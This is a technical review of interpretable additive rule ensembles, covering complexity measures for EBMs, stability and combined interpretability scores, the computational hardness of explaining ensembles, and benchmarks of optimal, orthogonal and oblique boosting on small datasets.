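The ranking of an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) can depend heavily on the counting convention. An EBM predicts by adding a constant, one function for each input and, optionally, some functions of two inputs. For each function of one input, the program divides the input's range into intervals, called bins, and assigns a number to each bin. During training, boosting improves one function at a time and returns to each repeatedly. To trace a prediction, a reader finds the bin that each input falls into and adds the numbers.

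Behzadimanesh and colleagues treat every step as a rule. With d inputs, b bins per input and k functions of two inputs, the model has

r = db + kb²

rules. Five inputs with four bins each give 20 rules, and two functions of two inputs add another 32. Under the ordinary complexity count, a rule with a lower and an upper limit costs five units: one for the rule, two for its conditions and two for the variables they use. That would give the EBM a total of 5r. But neighbouring steps share a threshold, so a reader needs to remember it only once. Behzadimanesh and colleagues therefore charge two units per step, one for its value and one for the threshold, which gives 2r.

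This choice matters because their comparison includes only models with a complexity of at most 100. The smallest number of bins they used was four. Ignoring functions of two inputs, an EBM with four bins per input stays within the limit for up to 12 inputs if each step counts as two units, but only for up to five inputs if each step counts as five. Of their 14 datasets, 11 have at most 12 inputs and five have at most five. The stricter count would therefore have excluded the EBM from six more datasets, even with the same predictions. For the six houses, a staircase with three steps has a complexity of six under the lenient count, the same as the two overlapping rules, and 15 under the strict one.

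Krishnamoorthy's results for the EBM look much worse. The EBM's functions have many bins, and inspecting the whole model takes 12,593 units on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. On recordings of brain activity with 178 inputs, it takes 145,155, more than for a random forest. The average over the twelve datasets is 13,597, about 190 times the average of 72 for Krishnamoorthy's own method, which builds a few small trees that share no variables. Part of the contrast with Behzadimanesh and colleagues is because their EBMs had at most ten bins per input. Checking a single prediction takes slightly fewer units for the EBM than for the small trees, with averages of 28.7 and 30.0.

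Readers usually see a staircase as a graph and may take in its shape at a glance, but the larger figure is also based on the assumption that they read it step by step. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examined such graphs for generalized additive models, the family that includes the EBM. In the study, 57 people rated the mental effort that 144 graphs required on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings.

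A staircase that only rises has no kinks, whether it has four steps or 400. If the finding carries over, a count of bins greatly overstates the effort of reading a smooth trend. The count may still be a fair measure for an auditor who needs to verify every value, since a sudden jump in a rising curve adds no kink but could matter for a patient just above it. The experiment was also narrow. Kruschel and colleagues removed all labels and context from the graphs, and they excluded 26 of the 83 recruits for not getting a perfect score on a short test of reading line graphs. Participants reported their own sense of effort, and they judged individual graphs rather than a model with 178 of them.

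### Stability of the rules

Unlike the previous measures, which describe one fitted model, stability describes whether the learning method would find similar rules in another sample of the same kind. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) counts stability among the minimum requirements for interpretable models, along with simplicity and accuracy, and notes that rule learners are often highly unstable. An unstable rule can be easy to read, but a reader may mistake it for a finding about the world when a slightly different sample would have produced another rule.

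Margot and Luta measure stability by splitting the training data into two random halves and learning a model from each. Exact thresholds almost never agree between two samples, so they first replace each threshold with the number of the bin it falls into. The score is then

2 × (number of rules the models share) / (total number of rules in both models).

The score ranges from 0, for no rules in common, to 1, for identical rule sets. Wider bins make matches more likely, so the score depends partly on how many bins the analyst chooses. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same rule would score 1.

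The stability score can also be low when two models make the same predictions. In the six-house example, one ensemble has the rules "at least 6" and "at least 8", and the other has "at least 6" and "at most 7". They share only one rule, so their stability is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, although all six predictions agree. Margot and Luta acknowledge that their measure compares only how rules are written, and suggest comparing the cases that rules cover instead. That would help with duplicated variables, but not with this pair, because "at least 8" and "at most 7" cover opposite sets of houses.

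### Combining the measures into one score

Margot and Luta combine three measures into a single interpretability score:

score = a × predictivity + b × stability + c × simplicity,

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Predictivity is one minus the normalized risk, using squared error for numerical outcomes and the share of wrong predictions for classes. Simplicity is the smallest sum of rule lengths among the methods compared, divided by the method's own sum. The simplest method therefore gets 1, and a method with ten times as many conditions gets 0.1.

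They used equal weights to keep things simple and write that choosing better ones remains future work. The weights can change which algorithm scores highest. On data on the performance of 209 computers, RuleFit scores 0.95 for predictivity, 0.27 for stability and 0.02 for simplicity, while SIRUS scores 0.46, 1.00 and 0.25. With equal weights, SIRUS scores 0.57 overall and RuleFit 0.41. If predictivity gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, RuleFit scores slightly higher than SIRUS.

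The ranking also depends on which methods are compared, because simplicity is measured relative to the method with the fewest conditions. Suppose method A has a predictivity of 0.5 and 10 conditions, method B has 0.8 and 20 conditions, and both are equally stable. With equal weights, A scores higher, since 0.5 + 1 is more than 0.8 + 0.5. If a third method with a single condition is added, A's simplicity falls to 0.1 and B's to 0.05, so B scores higher than A although neither model has changed. Margot and Luta state that the score has meaning only within the set of methods compared.

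Including accuracy in the score is harder to defend, because a model can then become "more interpretable" by predicting better with the same number of rules, which doesn't make it easier to read. Margot and Luta argue that accurate predictions justify confidence in the model. *SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) extends their score with a component for the complexity of the rules. It also proposes a Rule Understandability Score, which combines stability, compactness and complexity and deliberately leaves out accuracy.

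They then compare models on understandability and accuracy separately. One model is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This avoids having to decide how much accuracy a gain in understandability is worth, and lets readers see when a model ranks well because of its accuracy rather than how understandable its rules are.

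## Theoretical results on how hard an ensemble is to explain

Counts of rules and conditions measure how much there is to read. Another measure comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed calling a type of model interpretable for a given kind of question if a computer can always answer that question in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. If the number of steps instead doubles with every added input, 50 inputs require more than a quadrillion steps.

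*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to ensembles and compares them with the single models they combine. The ensembles, which include boosted trees, choose between yes and no by a majority vote or a weighted sum.

By this definition, reading one rule and adding up the contributions for one case are easy in any rule ensemble, because a computer has to check each condition only once. The hard questions are about how changing some of the inputs would affect the prediction.

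### Five questions about a prediction

The ensemble for the six houses starts at 1, adds 2 if a house has at least 6 rooms, and adds another 3 if it has at least 8. We call a house expensive if its predicted value is above 3.5. Most of the theory uses yes-or-no inputs, so we treat the two conditions as separate inputs. The eight-room house meets both, so its predicted value is 6 and it counts as expensive.

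A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, as the petal width did for one of the Iris flowers. "At least 8" is sufficient here, because the predicted value is then 4 or 6. "At least 6" is not, because it could then be 3. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has one input. Bassan and colleagues separate the problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason from that of checking whether a given set is sufficient.

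A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can reverse the prediction if their values change. The smallest one is again "at least 8", since the value drops to 3 without it. The completion count, a softer version of sufficiency, is the share of combinations of the remaining inputs that leave the prediction unchanged. If only "at least 6" is fixed, the count is one half.

Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others vary at random. With n inputs, input i receives

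φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The Shapley value of i is the average change in the expected prediction when the value of i becomes known, taken over all orders of learning the values. Suppose each of the two house conditions holds half the time, independently of the other. The expected value of a house is then 3.5. Learning that the house has at least 6 rooms raises it by 1, and learning that it has at least 8 raises it by 1.5, in either order. The Shapley values are 1 and 1.5, which together with 3.5 make 6. But "at least 6" has a Shapley value of 0 for the decision "expensive", because that decision depends only on the other condition.

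These definitions consider every combination of inputs, even impossible ones such as a house with at least 8 rooms but not at least 6. Because they include that house, "at least 8" is not a sufficient reason for the exact value 6. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports the common criticism that sufficient and contrastive reasons can be excessively large or uninformative because they must hold over the entire range of inputs.

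### Number, size and type of base model

The table gives the results for yes-or-no decisions. "Fast" means polynomial time. No known method always solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems quickly, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem or a counterexample to a coNP-complete one. Problems marked Σ₂ are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution is a coNP problem. Problems marked #P require counting solutions.

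| Question | One tree | Many trees | Fixed number of trees | Few linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete with two |
| Smallest contrastive reason | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete with two |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | NP-hard even with one | Σ₂-complete with five |
| Completion count | fast | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete with one |
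| Shapley values | fast | #P-hard | fast | #P-complete with one |

The results for many trees stay the same even if every tree has at most some constant size, so limiting the number of trees makes the ensemble tractable but shrinking them doesn't. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows why by merging the trees. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf (end point) of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the merged tree, and so on, then labels each final leaf with the ensemble's decision. If k trees have at most m leaves each, the final tree has at most m^k. Three trees with 20 leaves each give at most 8,000 leaves, which a computer can search easily, but a hundred such trees could give 20^100. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones.

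Linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, behave differently. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons for a single linear model. Finding the smallest contrastive reason becomes hard with an ensemble of just two, because they can encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. One model can test whether the total is above the target and the other whether it is below, and if neither is true, the total equals the target. Combining neural networks adds no further difficulty of this kind, since an ensemble of networks can be rewritten as one larger network that is about as hard to explain as any other.

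*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), a survey, finds that the smallest input change that would alter a prediction is hard to compute for most single models as well as for ensembles. The exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers (where raising an input can move the prediction in only one direction).

### A proof with museum guards

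Bassan and colleagues prove that smallest contrastive reasons are hard to find by using an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. An example of this problem is finding the smallest number of guards who can watch all the corridors joining a museum's rooms, if a guard in a room can watch every corridor that ends there.

In outline, the proof turns any such museum into an ensemble. Each room becomes a yes-or-no input for whether it has a guard. Each of the n corridors becomes a small tree that outputs "yes" if neither of its two rooms has a guard. Another n − 1 trees always output "yes". If any corridor is unwatched, at least n of the 2n − 1 trees output "yes", which is a majority; otherwise only n − 1 do. The ensemble therefore predicts "yes" exactly when some corridor is unwatched.

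With no guards, the ensemble predicts "yes". The smallest change that reverses this prediction is to add the smallest set of guards that watches every corridor. A fast method for finding the smallest change for any ensemble would therefore solve the guard problem quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Each tree in the construction tests at most two inputs, so the proof also applies to ensembles of very small trees.

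### What follows for rules

Bassan and colleagues don't treat rules as a separate type of model, so most of what follows is an inference from their results. A rule can be written as a tree in which one path ends in "fires" and every other path ends in "does not fire". A rule with three conditions becomes a tree with four leaves. The corridor trees in the proof already have this form, but a rule ensemble can express the same museum more directly, with a constant of −0.5 and, for each corridor, a rule such as "no guard in room A AND no guard in room B" that contributes +1.

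For three rooms all connected to each other, the score without guards is 2.5. One guard lowers it to 0.5 and two lower it to −0.5, so the smallest change that makes the score negative involves two inputs. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for rule ensembles in general, even if every rule has only two conditions and all rules contribute equally.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that some explanations are hard to compute for a single unordered rule set whose rules all predict the same class, even when each rule has at most a constant number of conditions. They also note that such sets can be harder to explain than trees. An additive ensemble can reproduce any rule set of this kind by using a constant of −0.5 and a contribution of +1 from each rule, so the same explanations are also hard to compute for additive ensembles.

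The number of rules matters much more than their length. Merging ten rules with three conditions each gives a tree with at most 4^10 leaves, about a million, which a computer can easily handle. With thirty rules, the limit is above 10^18. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that for majority votes of rule sets or rule lists, all the explanations they study are tractable if the total number of rules is small, however long the rules are. This supports limiting the number of rules, but not the idea that short rules alone make an ensemble easy to explain.

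Ensembles whose rules each have only one condition are an exception. They fit the definition in *Additive Models Explained* (2025), where each input has its own function and a threshold on the sum decides the class. To check whether a set of inputs is sufficient, a program can set each remaining input independently to the value that most favours the opposite class. The set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same. This check fails with two conditions per rule, because the worst value of one input can depend on another. Conditions on weighted sums of inputs can make checking hard even for a single rule, since two such conditions can encode the subset sum problem.

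Shapley values are also easier to compute than the table suggests if the reader wants to explain the score rather than the yes-or-no decision. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its parts, so a program can compute them for each rule separately and add the results. A rule that uses three inputs has only eight subsets to consider, and all other inputs have a Shapley value of zero for that rule. If the inputs are independent, the calculation is fast even for thousands of short rules. Bassan and colleagues mention a similar contrast for linear models, whose Shapley values are feasible to compute for numerical predictions but can become intractable for class predictions.

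### The assumptions behind the results

The results marked NP-complete, coNP-complete or Σ₂-complete rule out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have no fast method for finding those solutions. No one has proved that P ≠ NP, as Lance Fortnow wrote in December 2026 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, on the blog Computational Complexity. If P = NP, all three kinds of problem have polynomial-time methods, though the counting problems might still be hard.

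Merging the trees is fast for any fixed number of trees, but each additional tree raises the exponent in the running time. Bassan and colleagues show that checking a sufficient reason for k trees is at least as hard as finding k mutually connected points in a network (the k-clique problem). This makes it W[1]-hard, and researchers believe that the exponent in any method for a W[1]-hard problem has to grow with k. If every tree has at most a constant number of leaves, as with short rules, the exponent need not grow, although each additional tree still multiplies the running time.

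The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to support more precise bounds. It states that every method for solving 3-SAT with n inputs needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing yes-or-no values that meet a list of requirements of the form "at least one of these three holds". OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents Anthropic's method.

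In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow lists bounds that depended on the hypothesis. Under one of them, the exponent for k-clique must grow in proportion to k, which would also have limited how slowly the exponent for k trees could grow. That bound is now unsupported, though Fortnow notes that it could still be true. The results in the table don't depend on the hypothesis. Researchers also still use W[1]-hardness as evidence of difficulty. Two weeks after the refutation, Siam (2026) relied on it in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* to argue that a method for simplifying logical formulas could not be extended much further.

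The refutation applies directly to some rule ensembles. If an ensemble has a constant of −0.5 and, for each requirement, a three-condition rule that adds 1 when the requirement is broken, then deciding whether the model ever predicts "no" is the same as solving 3-SAT. In theory, the new algorithms do this in less than exponential time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

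### Solvers in practice

A hardness proof shows that no fast method can explain every ensemble, but a fast method may still work on the ensembles people train. The museum ensembles were designed to be difficult. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers can work well on the problems people care about. Researchers have encoded tree ensembles as logical formulas and used such solvers to find explanations with formal guarantees.

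For a fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues describe one method based on the fact that a sufficient reason must share at least one input with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, all the inputs in some contrastive reason could change and reverse the prediction. A program can list the contrastive reasons that contain no smaller one, and a solver can then search for the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from each. A reader who doesn't need the smallest sufficient reason can start with all the inputs and test them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest remain sufficient. The result has no unnecessary inputs, though a smaller sufficient set may exist.

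Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, explain tree ensembles using answer set programming, in which a user describes what a solution must look like and a general-purpose solver searches for one. They turn every leaf of a trained ensemble into a candidate rule, so 100 trees of height 5 give at most 3,200 rules. The solver then selects a set of these rules based on any limits and preferences the user states, for example on accuracy or the number of conditions. To explain a single prediction, it considers only the rules relevant to that case.

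Takemura and Inoue call their explanations heuristic because the selected rules approximate the ensemble without being formally correct. Each rule keeps the conditions of its path through a tree but predicts the most common class among the cases it covers, so it loses the path's contribution to the boosted ensemble's prediction. The solver therefore selects rules, which is a difficult problem, but it doesn't prove which inputs guarantee the original model's prediction.

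Even an exact answer may not help a reader. The merged tree for ten rules can have a million leaves, too many for anyone to read, yet it counts as interpretable for most of the five questions because a computer can search it quickly. A sufficient reason with 40 inputs is similarly hard to use, however fast a program finds it. Conversely, a person can easily see how many guards a three-room museum needs, although the general problem is NP-complete.

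## Benchmarks of small ensembles learned directly

Greedy boosting often needs more rules than necessary to reach a given accuracy. Its search can miss good combinations of conditions, the usual scores for choosing a rule don't account for refitting, and conditions on single inputs fit slanted boundaries poorly. Between 2021 and 2026, Mario Boley and colleagues, mostly at Monash University, published a remedy for each. They tested them on overlapping collections of datasets, so most of the evidence below comes from one group and a fairly narrow range of problems.

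### Finding the best rule in each round

Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Short than Greedy*, replaced the greedy search with branch-and-bound, which finds the highest-scoring rule without trying every rule. Apart from a constant factor, their score is

(sum of gradients)² / (λ + sum of second derivatives),

where both sums run over the cases the rule covers. For squared loss with λ = 0, it ranks rules in the same order as ENDER's gradient-boosting score.

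The search also starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, but it keeps every partial rule that could still lead to the best one. Adding a condition can only remove cases from a rule's coverage, so no extension of the rule can score higher than the best-scoring subset of the cases it covers. The program finds that subset quickly by sorting the cases by the ratio of their gradient to their second derivative. If that subset scores below the best rule found so far, the program skips all extensions of the partial rule.

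Among the six houses, "at least 8" has a gradient-boosting score of 3.5 in the first round. The highest-scoring subset of the houses covered by "at most 7" is the three small houses, which score 4.5/√3, or about 2.6. That is below 3.5, so the program can discard "at most 7" and every longer rule that contains it. It also saves time by examining only one rule from each group that covers the same training cases.

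Boley and colleagues compared optimal and greedy search on 24 problems, using ensembles of one to ten rules without refitting. They averaged the AUC or R² over all sizes and five random splits of the data. Optimal search did better on all 24, though usually not by much. In their table of results, the gain exceeds 0.01 on 14 problems (they give 19 in the text) and 0.03 on four. The largest gain was on data about national happiness, where R² rose from 0.599 to 0.653. Optimal search took less than five times as long as greedy search on 13 problems, but on staff data from IBM it took 99 minutes, compared with 44 seconds for greedy search.

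For used-car prices, optimal search found these five rules:

| Contribution | Conditions |
|---|---|
| +16,192 | at least 100 horsepower AND built in 2003 or later |
| +10,596 | at least 180 horsepower AND built in 2009 or later AND "count" at most 86 |
| −8,360 | 100 to 180 horsepower AND built from 2003 to 2009 |
| +5,837 | at least 180 horsepower AND built in 2003 or earlier |
| +2,497 | at most 70,000 km driven |

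Greedy search found almost the same first two rules, but then added a single condition for cars built in 2015 or later, which improved the predictions much less. It didn't find the rule about mid-powered cars until the fifth round, so its ensembles of three and four rules were clearly less accurate.

The rule about mid-powered cars is also easy to misread on its own. Its contribution of −8,360 makes these cars look cheap, but every car it covers also receives +16,192 from the first rule. The negative contribution only corrects the first rule, which adds too much for some of the cars it covers. A 150-horsepower car from 2006 with 100,000 km therefore has a predicted price of 7,832. A 90-horsepower car of the same age and mileage activates no rule, and its predicted price is zero because this model has no constant.

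Better search can also produce more meaningful rules. On tic-tac-toe boards, optimal and greedy search both began with a rule for an x in the centre. Optimal search then added rules for four complete winning lines, three for x and one for o. Greedy search's second rule, for boards with an x in the bottom-right corner and an empty centre, had little effect, and the search found only three winning lines. Averaged over all sizes, the AUC was 0.804 for optimal search and 0.752 for greedy search.

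### Choosing rules with refitting in mind

The example of three cases with outcomes −10, −6 and 5 showed that the gradient-boosting score can rank the wrong rule highest because it doesn't account for refitting. Yang and colleagues' orthogonal gradient boosting corrects this with a new score.

Their method treats a rule's coverage as a list of numbers, with a 1 for each covered case and a 0 for each other case. By refitting, the program can already produce any weighted sum of the lists in the model. It therefore splits a candidate's list into a part that such a sum can reproduce and a remainder that it can't. The new score is

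|sum of gradients over the covered cases| / (length of the remainder + ε),

where length is the square root of the sum of squares and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If λ is above zero, the program also removes the reproducible part from the gradients. With λ = 0, refitting has already done so.

In the three-case example, the model already contains a rule with the list (1, 1, 0), and the broad candidate has the list (0, 1, 1). The multiple of the existing list closest to the broad candidate's list is half of it, (½, ½, 0). Subtracting this leaves a remainder of (−½, ½, 1) with a length of 1.22, so the broad candidate scores 7/1.22, or 5.7. The narrow candidate, (0, 0, 1), does not overlap with the existing rule, so it still scores 5. The program therefore picks the broad candidate. Overlap with an existing rule shortens the remainder and so raises the score, because refitting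 can correct errors where the two rules overlap.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 34 datasets, using five random splits of each and ensemble sizes up to about 50. Orthogonal boosting had the lowest average test risk on 23 of the datasets. On used-car prices, it reached a normalized risk of 0.135 at size 27, while the best alternative needed size 46. Only the rule-extraction method SIRUS did better at the smallest sizes, and it fell behind above a size of about 15.

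Refitting alone made no significant difference in these experiments, but combining it with the new score improved 78.9% of the ensembles. Replacing greedy search with branch-and-bound then improved 63.4% of them further. Branch-and-bound can miss the best rule, because the limit it uses to skip rules is only a heuristic for this score.

The new orthogonal score also tends to choose broader rules than the gradient-boosting score. When Yang and colleagues applied the scores to the same current model, the orthogonal score picked the rule with larger coverage in 78.6% of comparisons with the gradient-boosting score, but in only 46.1% of comparisons with the gradient sum. Broad rules tend to be shorter, but they also overlap more, which makes each rule's contribution depend more on the other rules.

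Orthogonal boosting still adds one rule at a time. *Gradient Boosting Versus Mixed Integer Programming* (2026) shows that in the worst case, gradient boosting can miss about half of the risk reduction achieved by the best model with the same number of terms. The exact bound for k terms is 1/2 − 1/(4k − 2). Mixed integer programming, a general method for problems with yes-or-no and whole-number choices, can instead choose all terms together. This often improved notably on boosting across 21 real datasets. On 12 of those datasets, boosting's shortfall was of the same order of magnitude as the bound.

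### Conditions on weighted sums

A rule with ordinary conditions covers a box, because each condition limits one input regardless of the others. An ensemble needs several boxes to follow a slanted boundary between two groups. An oblique condition, which limits a weighted sum of inputs, can follow it directly.

*Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with images of genuine and forged banknotes, using two measurements, the variance and skewness of the processed image. Ordinary boosting produced two rules with four conditions in all. The paper's method produced a single rule, which contributes −3.85 if 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness is at least −0.28.

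An ordinary search can try every threshold on every input, but there are far too many possible weighted sums to try. Behzadimanesh and colleagues therefore turn the search for a condition into a classification problem. Suppose the program is looking for a rule that raises predictions. It should cover the cases whose predictions are too low and leave out those whose predictions are too high. If each case has a weight equal to the size of its gradient, then

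gradient sum = (total weight of the cases to cover) − (weight of the cases on the wrong side).

In the first round with the six houses, the cases to cover are the three large houses, which have a total weight of 4.5. "At least 6" puts no house on the wrong side and scores 4.5. "At least 7" leaves out a house with a weight of 0.5 and scores 4. "At least 5" includes a small house with a weight of 1.5 and scores 3. These scores are the same as before. For a rule that lowers predictions, the program swaps the two groups.

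Maximising the gradient sum is thus the same as finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error. That problem is hard, so the program replaces the count of errors with the logistic loss, which turns the problem into a weighted logistic regression. The result may not be the best possible condition, but standard software computes it quickly.

To keep the sum short, the program adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It adjusts the penalty until the desired number of inputs remains, then refits their coefficients without the penalty.

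Behzadimanesh and colleagues improved the search in 2026. Their program now builds one candidate rule for each total number of variables from one to five. At each step, it either adds a variable to an existing condition, whose variables and coefficients may all change, or adds a new condition on one variable. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out data. This makes the program less likely to use up its variables on one long sum when two simple conditions would work better.

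### The 14-dataset benchmark

The 2025 article compared oblique and ordinary boosting on ten datasets, with at most 500 training cases each. The accuracy target for each dataset was the average test risk of ordinary boosting over all the sizes tried. Oblique boosting reached the target with a lower median complexity on all ten datasets, for example 22 against 36 for predicting California house prices and 6 against 17 for recognising a speaker's gender from voice measurements.

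The 2026 benchmark instead uses fixed targets of 25%, 50% and 75% below the risk of a constant prediction. It covers 14 datasets and repeats each experiment 15 times. Each time, a method learns from a random sample of at most 3,000 cases, drawn with replacement, and makes predictions for the cases not drawn. Complexity is the number of rules, conditions and variables used, with an upper limit of 100. Behzadimanesh and colleagues report medians because a method has no finite complexity in a repetition where it misses the target, so a mean can't be calculated.

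Each pair in the table gives the median complexity of ordinary boosting, then of oblique boosting. A dash means the median run did not reach the target within the limit.

| Dataset | 25% lower risk | 50% lower risk | 75% lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 8 / 9 | 24 / 12 | 89 / 32 |
| Liver disorders | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Diabetes | 16 / 7 | – / – | – / – |
| Breast cancer | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 | – / 9 |
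| Banknotes | 3 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 35 / 5 |
| Red wine | 38 / 12 | – / – | – / – |
| Car prices | 5 / 6 | 10 / 6 | 19 / 16 |
| Friedman 1 | 12 / 6 | 26 / 13 | 80 / 59 |
| Friedman 2 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 7 | 13 / 16 |
| Friedman 3 | 7 / 5 | 14 / 13 | – / 84 |
| Magic | 29 / 13 | – / – | – / – |
| Adult | 28 / 7 | – / – | – / – |
| Voice | 3 / 7 | 3 / 7 | 15 / 7 |
| California housing | 5 / 7 | 38 / 20 | – / – |

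At the easiest target, oblique boosting has the lower median on seven datasets and ordinary boosting on six. The counts are seven and two at 50%, and seven and one at 75%.

Which method gives the simpler model depends on the target risk reduction. On the voice data, ordinary boosting reduces the risk by more than half with one rule containing one ordinary condition, which is a complexity of 3. Oblique boosting starts with a more complicated model, but that model already meets the 75% target, for which ordinary boosting needs a complexity of 15. The oblique search picks its candidate by validation loss, even if a simpler rule would be good enough. On California housing, ordinary boosting is simpler at the 25% target but needs almost twice the complexity of oblique boosting at 50%.

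The benchmark also includes RuleFit with oblique trees, the EBM, and neural rule ensembles, whose terms add varying amounts instead of constants. Against all four competitors, oblique boosting had the lowest median complexity, or tied for it, on 7 of the 13 datasets where any method reached 25%, 5 of 9 at 50% and 7 of 8 at 75%. RuleFit with oblique trees was the simplest method at 50% on car prices (complexity 4) and Friedman 1 (complexity 7). The EBM was never the simplest, because its complexity is at least 32 even with only four inputs.

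These results probably overstate the advantage of weighted sums. The benchmark's ordinary boosting refits its contributions, but it uses greedy search and the gradient sum instead of branch-and-bound and the orthogonal score. Some of its extra rules may therefore come from a weaker learning method rather than the limits of ordinary conditions. For each target, the benchmark also reports the smallest ensemble that reached it on the test data. Someone building a model has to choose its size without the test data and could easily pick a larger one.

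Tuning also matters, especially on small datasets. When Behzadimanesh and colleagues chose λ using the test data, the median complexity for the 75% target on Iris fell from 89 to 44 for ordinary boosting and from 32 to 8 for oblique boosting.

### Small size or noisy data

No method reached the 50% target on liver disorders, diabetes, red wine, magic or adult, and none reached the 75% target on California housing. The limit of 100 units of complexity may be too low. The data may also be noisy. Two patients with the same recorded inputs can have different outcomes, and no model of any size can predict both correctly. A benchmark that includes only small models can't distinguish these two explanations, because either would keep small models below the target. The models may also have had too little training data. The California data contain 20,640 cases, but each model learned from at most 3,000.

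A large model trained on the same splits would help separate these explanations. The closest substitute is the 2021 benchmark, in which Boley and colleagues also ran RuleFit without a size limit. RuleFit reached an R² of only 0.456 with 53 rules on diabetes and 0.449 with 138 rules on red wine. A 50% reduction in risk requires an R² of about 0.5, so small size is probably not the main obstacle on these two datasets. On the artificial Friedman 3 dataset, RuleFit reached 0.881 with 192 rules. The size limit seems to matter there, because in the 2026 benchmark only oblique boosting met the 75% target, and it needed a complexity of 84. The comparison is rough, since the two benchmarks used different splits and amounts of training data.

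The gap between training and test risk also hints at whether more rules would help. For liver disorders, ordinary boosting with a complexity of up to 50 had a median normalized risk of 0.71 on the training data but 1.01 on the test data. Its rules were already fitting noise in the training data, so adding more would be unlikely to help. For California housing, the figures were 0.45 and 0.47. The small model was not overfitting much, and more rules might have improved it. The gaps for magic and adult are similarly small, but they would also be small if the inputs were only weakly related to the outcome.

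The choice of loss also affects which targets can be reached. When the error rate (the share of wrong classifications) was used instead of the logistic loss, oblique boosting did achieve a 50% reduction on magic and liver disorders, with complexities of 43 and 58, while ordinary boosting did not on either dataset. The error rate depends only on which class has the higher predicted probability, while the logistic loss also penalises inaccurate probabilities.

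### Reading a weighted sum

Behzadimanesh and colleagues give an example of a weighted sum that is easy to understand. They modelled people's propensity to diabetes using the 2017–18 US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. After they took logarithms of the inputs, their method learned a condition on a weighted sum that represents the body-mass index. The oblique ensemble was simpler than the ordinary one and had about the same logistic loss.

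The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so its logarithm is a weighted sum:

log(body-mass index) = log(weight) − 2 × log(height).

A limit on the index is therefore an oblique condition with coefficients 1 and −2. An index of 30 corresponds to about 77 kg at a height of 1.60 m and 97 kg at 1.80 m. No single weight threshold suits both heights, so ordinary rules have to approximate the limit with several combinations of weight and height.

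A doctor can understand such a condition quickly, largely because medicine already has a name and familiar thresholds for the quantity. If the program had learned coefficients of 1 and −1.7, the condition would have the same complexity count, but few doctors would know what a normal value was. The sum of variance and skewness in the banknote rule has no familiar meaning either.

The California model is a harder test. In the ensembles printed in the 2026 article, ordinary boosting needs five rules with 14 conditions to halve the risk, and oblique boosting needs two rules with three conditions. One of the oblique rules adds 0.94 to the predicted price if

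0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02.

This rule has a sensible interpretation, though it looks opaque. California's coast runs roughly from north-west to south-east, so subtracting latitude and longitude with nearly equal weights gives a higher value near the coast than inland. Higher income also raises the sum. The rule therefore covers districts close to the sea, and districts further inland if their residents earn enough. Ordinary conditions on latitude and longitude can only approximate this with boxes.

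For a district with an income of 5 on the data's scale, 30-year-old houses and one bedroom on average, the sum is about 85.3 in San Francisco, where the rule fires, and about 83.6 in Sacramento, where it doesn't. But if the coefficient for longitude were 0.985, which would round to 0.98 or 0.99, the sum for Sacramento would be about 84.2 and the rule would fire. Longitudes in California are around −120, so any rounding error in the coefficient is multiplied by about 120, and a reader can't always tell from the printed rule which cases it covers.

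The complexity count also leaves out some of the work of checking the rules by hand. The printed ordinary ensemble has a complexity of 33 and the oblique one 15, but the oblique ensemble also requires seven multiplications and seven additions or subtractions. If each of these operations counted as one unit, its total would be 29, slightly below the ordinary ensemble's 33. If each multiplication counted as three units, the total would be 43 and the ordinary ensemble would be simpler.

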